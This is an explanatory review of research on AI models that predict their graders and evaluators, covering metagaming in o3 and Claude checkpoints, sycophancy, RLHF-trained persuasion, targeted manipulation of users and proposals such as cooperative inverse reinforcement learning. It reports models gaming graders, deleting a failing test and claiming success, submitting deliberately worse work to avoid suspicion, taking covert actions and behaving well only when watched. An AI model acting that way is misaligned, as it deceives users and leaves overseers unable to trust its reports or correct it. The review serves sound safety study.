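The model's actions also showed metagaming, since later checkpoints searched their files for a grader more often. Højmark and colleagues found that both early and late checkpoints did this in up to a third of samples in tests of reward-seeking. In such tests, the checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so counting only what models write would miss some of the behaviour.

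More metagaming did not always lead to different behaviour. In one test, the model filled in a private survey about its wish for power and then had to give a copy to a safety board. Over training, it reasoned more about who might be checking, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the beginning. A model can also be wrong about what an evaluator rewards. It may recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but decide that the test rewards following them.

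A comparison of the late checkpoint with the released o3 suggests that safety training has mixed effects. On an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the quiz where high scores prevented deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the test with falsified reports, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

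OpenAI's researchers point out two possible explanations for the last result, an apparent success. The model may have learned to be honest for the intended reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing about its evaluators. Changing the released model's beliefs about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with the checkpoints, could help distinguish these explanations.

Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. These figures come from different models, so they are not directly comparable. They also cover only reasoning that the models wrote down.

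### Grader awareness that models do not write down

Anthropic looks for unwritten reasoning with an *activation verbaliser*, which turns a model's activations into a written description of what they seem to represent. Anthropic used it on two episodes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview and described the phenomenon as rare.

In the first episode, the task prohibited macros, Python and scripts. The model used macros anyway, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true at the top of its script. The script never used the variable. The verbaliser described this assignment as a marker for "potential checkers" and a possible way to avoid detection, though the model had written nothing about grading.

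In the second case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files. Its solution broke another test, so the model deleted that test's file, arguing that removing a file is different from modifying it. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbaliser found reasoning about a grader in about 10% of the tokens (words or parts of words), including worry about a penalty for deleting tests. According to the prompt, most of the model's reward would come from fixing the tests, so it is not surprising that the model represented being graded.

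Anthropic did not test whether this grader awareness influenced what the model did in either case. A second tool, a *sparse autoencoder*, did not confirm the awareness. It breaks activations down into many separate features, and Anthropic found one connected with knowingly breaking rules but none for graders. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned a grader feature, and trusts the verbaliser because it described a grader at so many points. But if the verbaliser tends to invent plausible motives, it could do so at many points too.

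Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that Anthropic detected grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, distinguishes two kinds of grader awareness. *Nominal* awareness means the model passively represents that a grader will score it, while *exploitative* awareness means it acts to satisfy the grader it presumes is there.

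Most of the awareness was nominal. Both kinds were much more common in programming environments where a model could easily exploit the grader than in those where it couldn't. Linear probes supported the verbaliser's findings, but the sparse autoencoders again detected nothing. Grader awareness also increased during training, consistent with the trend in o3.

### Turning grader awareness down

Anthropic's researchers tested whether grader awareness affects behaviour by *steering*, which means adding or subtracting a pattern of activations while the model is running. Their pattern for grader awareness was the difference between the model's activations on prompts that mentioned grading and its activations on similar prompts that didn't. When they subtracted this pattern from Mythos 5's activations, three behaviours that graders seemed to reward became less common, and the model earned less reward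 in the same environments.

So the representation had some effect on what the model did, but most of the changes were to superficial habits of style and presentation that developers might not even want. Anthropic did not see the dramatic increase in bad behaviour that one would expect if the model behaved well only because it thought a grader was watching. This is reassuring about Mythos 5, though steering may have weakened the representation without removing it.

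In an earlier experiment on Mythos Preview, researchers suppressed representations of being in a test, a related but different belief, and got a somewhat different result. The model wrote less about being tested and behaved worse, mainly by cooperating more with people who wanted to misuse it. Scores for deceiving users rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. The experiment suggests that beliefs about being tested had made the model look somewhat safer than it was.

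Representations of grader awareness in Mythos 5 were less active in deployment than in the relevant training environments. When the researchers made those environments look more like deployment, some of the model's programming habits changed a lot, but its grader awareness fell only modestly. Something other than grader awareness must therefore explain part of the difference between the model's behaviour in training and in deployment.

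### How far can the transcripts and tools be trusted?

A model can mention a grader in its chain of thought without the grader affecting its answer. OpenAI's researchers often couldn't tell from a transcript why the model had misbehaved, or even whether it thought it was in training or in a test. The model came to use "watchers" and "scoreboard" for monitoring outside the story, and "Redwood", the name of a research organisation, for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. A reader looking for scheming could easily read it into such text.

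The tools for reading activations are also fallible. A verbaliser's description is a guess, and there is no independent record of the model's thoughts to check it against. A probe can respond to something that usually accompanies grading, such as a file of unit tests, rather than to grading itself. Steering tests whether a pattern has an effect, but the pattern may combine several ideas. Anthropic's case is stronger because several tools gave consistent results, but they all examine the same activations.

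Critics of this evidence can also argue that models have *split personas*. On this account, a model learns to play several characters and picks one that suits the situation. It plays a competitor who wants to score well when given a programming task with visible tests, and a helpful assistant who hardly thinks about graders when it is in a conversation. If this is right, describing the whole model as wanting approval would be misleading.

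The account fits the finding that grader awareness is concentrated in certain programming environments and weaker in deployment. It may also be compatible with the view of Højmark and colleagues, who treat reward-seeking as something a model does on particular kinds of task. In their experiment, the competitor still has to act on a belief about what the grader rewards, or the two copies would behave alike. But the account changes how far one should expect the behaviour to spread, since an assistant might write code to please its grader and still tell a manager the truth about a sales report.

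OpenAI's study offers limited evidence about these characters. Its researchers found no sign that the o3 checkpoint had adopted an openly villainous persona like those seen in some other experiments, but a character that cares only about its score would not need to sound like a villain.

### Is a belief about a grader a model of a mind?

A grader can be a program that runs unit tests. Such a program has no beliefs, and an agent can predict its output as it would predict the behaviour of any other mechanism. In the experiment on coding style, a copy only needed to know that graders reward comprehensions. That is a belief about an evaluator, but not about what the evaluator notices or thinks. The copies also often followed a supposed program over the wishes of people, so the experiment is poor evidence that they model human minds.

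In some metagaming, the model reasons about an evaluator as well as a scoring rule. In one of OpenAI's tests, the instructions told the model not to use code for its calculations. Its reasoning went from whether anyone would know if it did, to the fact that the monitors could see its code, to a decision to obey. This required it to represent what someone else could observe. Højmark and colleagues also cite an episode in which Mythos Preview obtained the correct answers to a task and submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Here the model predicted what a person checking its work would conclude.

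Some models go further and reason about what evaluators want them to think. When the reward-hacking model wondered whether the information about grading was a red herring, it was considering that someone might have planted a belief to see what it would do. Models that treated a stated grader preference as a trap reasoned similarly. They supposed that the testers wanted them to think the grader preferred one style, to find out whether they would abandon their users.

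Text of this kind shows that a model can produce nested reasoning about other minds, but not that the reasoning is accurate. The reward hacker guessed that the test was about following a hierarchy of instructions, when the researchers were comparing the grader with OpenAI's leadership. It then used the grader's preferred quotation marks anyway. The model may also have learned from stories and research papers that an obvious conflict in a prompt is usually a trap. It could then respond to the conflict as a surface cue and write the explanation that normally goes with it.

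Psychologists face a similar problem with children, and often test whether a child can predict what someone with a false belief will do. One could test the sales assistant in the same way. Suppose two reviewers have the same habits and the same access to the source data. One knows that nobody has checked the total, while the other wrongly believes that a colleague has. An assistant that represents reviewers' beliefs should expect the second reviewer to be less likely to check, and if it acts on the verdict it predicts, it should conceal more errors from that reviewer. An assistant that knows only what reviewers reward would treat both the same. Højmark and colleagues changed what the grader rewards, but not what any evaluator believed.

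## What are the risks of an agent that predicts its evaluators?

An agent that predicts its evaluators can exploit their weaknesses, behave well only when it expects to be judged, and pass tests of values it doesn't hold. If training rewards it for gaming a score, it may also start to misbehave in tasks unrelated to scoring. A faulty reward alone can produce some of this misconduct, even in an agent that has no model of its evaluators.

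### Telling people what they want to hear

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. Evaluators who like agreement will reward it, and an agent can easily predict which answer will please a user who has stated an opinion. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user said he liked it and less when he said he disliked it. When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the mistake, although they could name the right poet if asked. When a user suggested a wrong answer but said he was really not sure, one model's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

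When the researchers also challenged correct answers by saying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A developer who measured honesty by counting admitted mistakes would have given this model a very high score.

Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic, to find out whether human judgements encourage sycophancy. A language model labelled each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

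Optimisation can magnify small preferences, but its effects here were mixed. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. Using the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model instead reduced the influence of users' mistakes and wrong suggestions. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human approval cannot be its only source.

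*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) traces one form of sycophancy to the training that follows text prediction. It measured 13 checkpoints from five families of models. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every checkpoint with further training did. If the objection named an alternative, most of these further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. A model weighing the objection as evidence should give up loosely held answers more often, so this looks more like a habit of deferring. The further training included imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so the result doesn't show that approval caused the habit.

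Similar sycophantic answers may also have different causes. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A program that read only the answers identified the kind 57.8% of the time, while the model's activations separated the three perfectly from layer 14 onward. The activations might partly reflect differences between the situations, but the result is still a reason not to infer a motive from a flattering answer.

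The word "sycophancy" suggests a motive. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that it traditionally means calculated insincerity for personal gain, and that current research doesn't check whether people perceive models' answers as sycophantic. Deferring to a user can also be reasonable, since the user may know more than the model, so the best evidence of a fault is a model abandoning a correct answer.

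### Convincing people without being correct

Evaluators also approve of errors they fail to notice, so training on their approval could make an agent more convincing without making it more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with real people. The researchers used reward models to train one small model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. They trained another to write programs, rewarding it if its program passed the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with about two simple tests each.

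Experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and programming students had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The table shows how training changed their judgements.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
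| Questions, general-purpose reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not become careless. Its wrong programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious errors that people look for. In the question task, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

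The training in this study, which researchers have often cited as a case of ordinary training producing a misleading model, was less ordinary than it seemed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). The code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the text the agent received, and the reward model received none of the passage. The agent could therefore rarely learn which answer was right, and the reward model could score an argument only on how it sounded.

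The critics repeated the training for the general-purpose reward model with full passages, a newer language model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text. But when they removed the text again and kept the newer model and other changes, accuracy did not fall as reward rose, although the model learned very little, so at least one of those changes must also have mattered. The critics tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with people.

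Wen and colleagues reply, in a section of *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that many training systems shorten their inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. That is a fair reason to limit the reward model, but not to hide the passage from the agent, which then has little to learn except how to persuade. The programming result is more reliable. The code cut short roughly a third of the problems, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

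The experiment shows that training can teach an agent to persuade when the reward barely depends on the truth. It gives much weaker evidence about how often this happens when agents and judges have the information they need. The agent could have produced all of these results without representing its evaluators, because a program that passes simple tests earns the same reward however the agent arrived at it.

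### Targeting the few people who can be manipulated

Companies can also train a model on ratings from its own users, such as a thumbs-up. The model then talks to the person who will judge it and may pick up clues about what that person will approve. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained for safety, and repeatedly retrained it on conversations that the users rated very well or very badly.

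When all the users rewarded harmful answers, the model soon learned to give them. It agreed with extreme political views, encouraged drug use and violence, and told users that a failed booking had succeeded. The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that most users were sensible and only a small group had descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when this group made up 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

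An example with invented numbers shows how a small group of gullible users can be enough to change a model's behaviour. Suppose good advice earns 0.5 from everyone, while encouragement earns 1 from gullible users and −1 from the rest. If 2% of users are gullible, a model that always gives good advice averages 0.5, one that always encourages averages −0.96, and one that encourages only the gullible users averages 0.51. The overall gain is tiny, but the reward doubles in conversations with gullible users, so training can favour encouragement there. A test on 100 random users would include only about two gullible ones, so it could easily miss this behaviour.

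The experiment used no real users. Williams and colleagues reply that the result matters if even a few people rate harmful answers highly, which is plausible. They also found similar harmful behaviour after training Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But they acknowledge that paid evaluators are harder to target, because a model usually has no information about which of them will judge its answer. The model can still exploit weaknesses that most evaluators share.

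The model could do all this by associating certain descriptions of users with reward. The effect remained when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible, but other features may still have distinguished the two groups. In a version where 10% of users were gullible, the model usually wrote in its reasoning that the harmful advice was for the user's own good. As in the gpt-oss-20b experiments, this may be a justification the model had learned to write rather than the cause of its answer.

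### Good conduct that depends on being judged

An agent can also behave well because it expects approval, and stop when it no longer expects it. Højmark and colleagues distinguish agents that seek approval for its own sake from agents that seek it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to themselves. If no grader is present, the first kind has no approval to seek, so its behaviour may drift from what its developers want. The second kind has no reason to satisfy graders who can no longer affect anything it cares about. In the extreme, either kind might try to take control of the reward process.

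There is some evidence that language models behave differently depending on how they expect to be judged. The late o3 checkpoint usually kept its promise only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The model took more covert actions when researchers removed thoughts about being tested from its reasoning, and fewer when they added such thoughts. But suppressing grader awareness in Claude Mythos 5 mostly changed its style, so these results don't show that all of a model's good conduct depends on being watched.

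An agent that is honest only because it might get caught becomes harder to deter as the chance of discovery falls. If that chance is 1%, the penalty must be more than 99 times what the agent gains from a successful lie. If it is one in 10,000, the penalty must be more than 9,999 times the gain. A much more powerful agent could reduce its chance of discovery and might also be able to prevent any punishment.

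In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers whether human morality has the same weakness. His argument again concerns a brain-like AI rewarded by approval, and he writes it as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist thinks approval keeps people cooperative because they have similar power and can catch and shame one another. When Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he imagines being exposed, and on this view the habit works because he could be. A superintelligent AI could find lies that were practically impossible to discover, and then nothing would stop it from telling them. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into admiring it.

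The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to someone who can't actually judge them, such as Jesus or a cartoon character. Nobody can gain by brainwashing a cartoon character, so wanting its approval doesn't lead to the same danger. That desire can become pride in being honest, which doesn't depend on anyone finding out.

The pessimist doubts that pride can last without real approval and disapproval, since people sometimes start behaving badly or irrationally when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist counters that Lee Kuan Yew stayed sane and humble through three decades of leading Singapore. Even if people need occasional contact with others who might catch them misbehaving, designers might be able to build an AI without that need. The pessimist suspects that the need has deeper causes that designers can't simply adjust.

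The optimist's best point is that fear of exposure doesn't fully explain Byrnes's honesty. The optimist also distinguishes caution from kindness, because a ruthless AI that feared exposure would wait until it had a very good plan. Byrnes concludes that some moral motives could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but that they need a particular kind of design.

His conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. One person's introspection can't rule out a fear of exposure that he doesn't notice, and even a powerful leader lives among people who can judge and oppose him. An imagined judge also can't restrain an agent that chooses the verdicts. The models that argued their way around their constitutions show how easily an agent can keep a standard in name while changing what it permits. The pessimist hasn't shown that pride must fail, but to rely on it, developers would need evidence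 from situations in which the agent really doesn't expect to be caught, and those are hard to create.

### When tests and corrections tell developers less

Developers use moral tests to find out how an agent will behave elsewhere. If the agent recognises the tests and predicts what they reward, developers learn less about its values when it passes.

Suppose developers think an assistant is equally likely to be honest or to do whatever it predicts its evaluators will approve. An honest assistant passes each test 95% of the time. An approval-seeking one also passes 95% of the tests it recognises, but only 35% of the rest. If it recognises half of the tests, it passes 65% of them, and ten independent passes should raise the developers' confidence that the assistant is honest from 50% to about 98%. If it recognises every test, ten passes should leave their confidence at 50%.

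An honest assistant may recognise the tests too, so recognition is not evidence of dishonesty. It only makes a pass less informative.

Standard tests can also miss misconduct because they don't include the situations in which it occurs. Williams and colleagues tested their manipulative models for sycophancy and toxicity and often found little change from the original model. For the model that targeted 2% of users, they found no difference. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the scores but hardly reduced harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. The tests rarely contained the kind of user the model had learned to manipulate, so it could pass them without recognising that they were tests.

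Looking inside the model may not help either. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that had detected flawed programs almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than chance on their own model's programs. One possible reason is that their model had learned to write programs that people misjudge without representing them as wrong, in which case there was no deception for the probe to detect.

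Correction may also change less than it appears to. Suppose developers catch the sales assistant hiding errors in footnotes and penalise it. It could learn that hiding errors is wrong, or only that its evaluators now read footnotes. Either lesson would stop it from hiding errors in footnotes, but only the first would affect its behaviour where nobody checks. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that safety training carried over less well to new situations when a model was more aware of its graders.

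OpenAI faced this problem when it trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against deception before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The tests covered more than 180 environments, which separate researchers had built to differ from those used in training, so the models had not just memorised how to act in them. But the models also became more aware of being tested, which by itself reduces covert actions. On a set of prompts that resembled ordinary use, deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the improvement was clearly smaller. The training probably reduced deception somewhat, but we can't tell from the tests alone how much of the larger fall would carry over to real use.

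Training might also leave bad behaviour in place under particular conditions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide broader misconduct, so that it appears only when the context contains certain cues. A developer who never tests the model with those cues could wrongly conclude that training had corrected the misconduct.

### Whether cheating leads to wider misconduct

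Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour sometimes produces others, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice and claimed that humans should be enslaved, although neither appeared in the examples.

Those models learned from examples rather than rewards. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reward hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Models that discovered how to cheat in programming environments from Anthropic's real training later misbehaved in unrelated situations. Being rewarded for cheating might teach a model that a high score matters more than doing the task, or that it is the kind of agent that breaks rules, and either lesson could affect its conduct well beyond programming.

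Later results suggest that the effect depends on how a model learns to cheat. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tested the finding at the UK AI Security Institute and reported some emergent misalignment outside a company's production training. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned several ways to cheat and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but it mostly looked for easy ways to succeed and did not become broadly misaligned.

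MacDiarmid and colleagues combined rewards with training on synthetic documents, whereas the model in the last experiment learned from rewards alone. The documents may have helped their models connect cheating with other bad behaviour, which could explain the different results, but the studies also differ in other ways. Together they show that reward hacking can lead to wider misconduct but doesn't always do so.

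An agent can do serious harm in pursuit of a score without broader malice. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July seemed to be mainly trying to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

### Which risks need a model of a mind?

An agent can commit most of this misconduct with much less than a model of what another person believes. The table lists the minimum it would need in each case.

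| Risk | What is enough to produce it |
|---|---|
| Convincing but wrong answers | A reward that misses the errors |
| Sycophancy | A reward for agreement, and a user who states a view |
| Manipulation of a few users | A reward from those users, and features that distinguish them |
| Wider misconduct after cheating | A reward for cheating, though the effect varies |
| Good conduct only when judged | A belief about whether a verdict will follow |
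| Passing tests without the value | Recognising the test and predicting what it rewards |

The first four risks require a faulty reward, so more accurate evaluators would remove much of their cause. The last two can arise even if every reward in training was correct, as with the sales assistant whose evaluators found nearly every error.

An agent can pose all of these risks without modelling a mind, because the grader it predicts may be a program that runs tests. But an agent that could model minds would be more dangerous in unfamiliar situations. An agent that has only learned which users reward flattery needs new feedback when it meets a different kind of person. One that can also infer what that person knows, wants and suspects may find their weaknesses in the first conversation.

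## How could training favour the intended value over the verdict?

Developers can try to remove the reward for misleading evaluators, change what an agent infers from its rewards, or make misleading behaviour easier to see. The most ambitious proposals change what the agent infers. Their designers expect the agent to model its evaluators, and want it to use that model to work out what people value, not just what they will approve of.

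### Approval as evidence

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent treats what a person does, including her approval, as evidence about her values. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues developed the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's reward function from her behaviour. The program shouldn't adopt that function as its own. A robot that sees its owner drink coffee every morning should learn to bring her coffee rather than to want coffee itself.

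The method is a game between a human and a robot, who share the reward function

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

where s is the state, aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for what the human values. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches her. Its payoff depends on the true θ, so it gains nothing from approval that she gives by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the pair can act optimally even if the robot keeps nothing from the past except its current probabilities.

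Suppose the sales assistant's manager values either accurate figures or reports that cause her no trouble, and the assistant starts out giving each a probability of 50%. It admits an error and she approves. If she would approve of an admission 90% of the time if she valued accuracy and 30% of the time if she valued a quiet life, Bayes' rule gives

P(accuracy | approval) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

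Next, the assistant conceals an error and she approves again. An agent that maximises approval would take this as a reason to conceal more errors, but the assistant in this game has to work out what her approval shows about her values. If it knows that she didn't check the total, it can tell that she would have approved whatever she valued, so its estimate that she values accuracy stays at 75%. If it wrongly believes that she checked, the estimate would fall to 25%, because a manager who valued accuracy might knowingly approve a wrong total only 10% of the time, and one who valued a quiet life 90% of the time.

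Suppose the choice that fits the manager's values is worth 1 and the other choice is worth −1. If the assistant thinks there is a 75% chance that admitting the next error fits her values, admitting it is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and concealing it is worth −0.5, even if she would never find out. At 25%, the figures are reversed. The assistant therefore needs an accurate model of the manager to stay honest, and it uses the same knowledge of what she checks that another agent would use to cheat. The design changes what the assistant infers from approval, but it does not make the manager harder to fool.

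The shared reward also gives people a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, two paperclips are worth 1.04 and one of each is worth 1, so a human working alone would make two paperclips. But if she did that here, a robot that knew nothing else about her preferences would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her, when 50 of each would be worth 50. She does better to make one of each, which is worth 0.04 less at first but shows the robot that she has only a slight preference. The people who trained virtual dogs also seemed to use their feedback to communicate.

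These games are hard to solve, but researchers have made progress. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume that the human acts rationally. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that assistants trained this way in a building game outperformed those trained by other methods, both in simulation and with real people. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that in the long run earn at least about 63% of what the best pair of policies would earn. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Listing the possible values of θ is much harder when θ describes someone's morals than when it describes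 what they want to build in a game.

### Can behaviour reveal values?

The assistant's conclusions depended on how often a manager with each set of values would approve. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a program can't learn these rates just by watching her. It models a person as a reward function R, which represents her values, and a *planner* p, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Whatever values the observer attributes to her, some planner would turn them into the same behaviour.

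A manager who approves of every report without checking the total might value accuracy but be too trusting. She might value a quiet life and be pursuing it perfectly. Or she might hate a quiet life and irrationally always do the opposite of what she wants. If each account includes the right planner, meaning the way she turns her values into actions, all three predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching her for longer won't show which is true. Without some assumption about the planner, an agent that acts on its best guess about her values can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

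When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work for inferring a person's values from her behaviour. The explanation that she values doing exactly what she does takes hardly any more information to state than the behaviour itself. An explanation in which she values accuracy but checks less carefully when she is tired has to describe her values and her tiredness separately. It is also easy to reverse an explanation by giving her the opposite values and a planner that pursues the opposite of the values it is given. Part of this argument is only semi-formal, because the simplicity of an explanation depends on the language used to write it.

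Armstrong and Mindermann think machines may still be able to learn human values, but only if designers add *normative assumptions*, assumptions about people's values or mistakes that can't be learned from observation. People already share many of these, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. For example, most people would say that a manager who approves a wrong total has missed the error.

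Other researchers have used a narrower version of this solution. They programmed in particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred a person's preferences and biases together. This works if the designers have thought of the right biases. Assuming that people make only random mistakes is less safe, as it was in policy shaping, because repeated mistakes then look like preferences.

Asking the manager what she wants doesn't avoid the problem in theory, because her answer is also behaviour that has to be interpreted. In practice, assuming that people usually mean what they say would rule out many of the strange explanations. A language model has probably picked up assumptions of this kind from human writing, although nobody chose or checked them. The objection is a good reason to doubt that an agent could learn morality from approval with no moral assumptions, but it is much weaker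 against designs that state their assumptions.

### Choosing what an informed person would approve of

An agent could instead predict the verdict of someone better informed than its real evaluators. In *Approval directed agents*, Paul Christiano describes an agent, Arthur, that estimates how highly its overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hugh doesn't have to rate anything, so Arthur can imagine him with hours to think, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight.

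TAMER predicts the signal its trainer will actually give, even if she has missed an error. Arthur instead estimates what Hugh would approve of if he understood the situation. That imagined Hugh would not approve of concealing an error, so Arthur should admit it even if he expects the real Hugh to miss it. If Arthur's estimates are accurate, he gains nothing by fooling the real Hugh.

Christiano argues that mistakes in this design would do less harm than mistakes in an agent's goals. If Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would work carelessly too, and people would probably notice. An agent with the wrong goal might try to hide the problem. The drawback is that Arthur acts only on ideas that look good to both him and Hugh. In chess, he would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best. Christiano suggests that Hugh could judge much smaller decisions, such as which line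 of play to examine next, so that the whole system could become smarter than Hugh.

The size of the differences between ratings also matters. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action turns out best and 0 to the others, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh can prevent this by rating unnecessary caution only slightly below the best action. If he gave waiting 0.995 when the bridge was safe, Arthur would wait.

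Christiano is unsure whether Arthur would be useful without an extremely capable overseer, or whether developers could define Hugh's approval from examples. He also worries that Arthur might develop goals of his own in order to predict Hugh well, such as finding actions that Hugh mistakenly rates highly. To prevent this, Christiano proposes that Arthur also choose his internal steps by Hugh's approval. Hugh would disapprove of a search for his mistakes, so Arthur wouldn't carry one out.

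The essay describes how Arthur should decide, but not how to train a neural network to decide that way. Christiano accepts that it would be difficult to find such an agent by testing many candidates and keeping those that win approval, since the ones kept might not seek the same approval elsewhere. Training a language model by reinforcement learning has a similar weakness. If all the ratings come from hurried evaluators, the model can't learn from them the difference between what Hugh says now and what he would say after several hours. Developers would need at least some ratings from people who had taken longer to decide.

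### Approval that turns into pride

Byrnes thinks people already have something like Christiano's imagined overseer. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, he describes Alex, who greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could win Hugh's approval by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. The real Hugh would be pleased later, but the Hugh Alex imagines is appalled by the plan now, which gives Alex a reason to drop it.

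The AI researcher Abram Demski described this structure in 2018. An agent that wants a person's future approval has a reason to brainwash her, but an agent that judges its plans by her present standards does not, because she would reject that plan. Demski also identified two difficulties. The agent considers too many plans for any person to inspect, so it needs a learned substitute for her, which may be wrong. The substitute also can't properly evaluate ideas that she wouldn't understand. Byrnes says he doesn't know how to solve either problem.

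He calls the mechanism behind Alex's pride *Approval Reward*. He hypothesises that the human brain has a built-in reward for when someone we like or admire thinks about us and feels good, and a penalty for when they feel bad. Just imagining their reaction gives a weaker reward. People imagine such reactions throughout the day, and so come to take pride in the traits their friends and idols admire, even when nobody is watching.

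Byrnes doesn't think pressing an ordinary reward button would do the same for a robot. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he argues that a robot rewarded whenever someone noticed it following rules would come to want that person to notice it following rules. *Reward Function Design* attributes this to the fact that a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught. Almost all reward functions in use depend only on what an agent visibly does or what happens in the world, whereas Approval Reward also depends on what the person is thinking.

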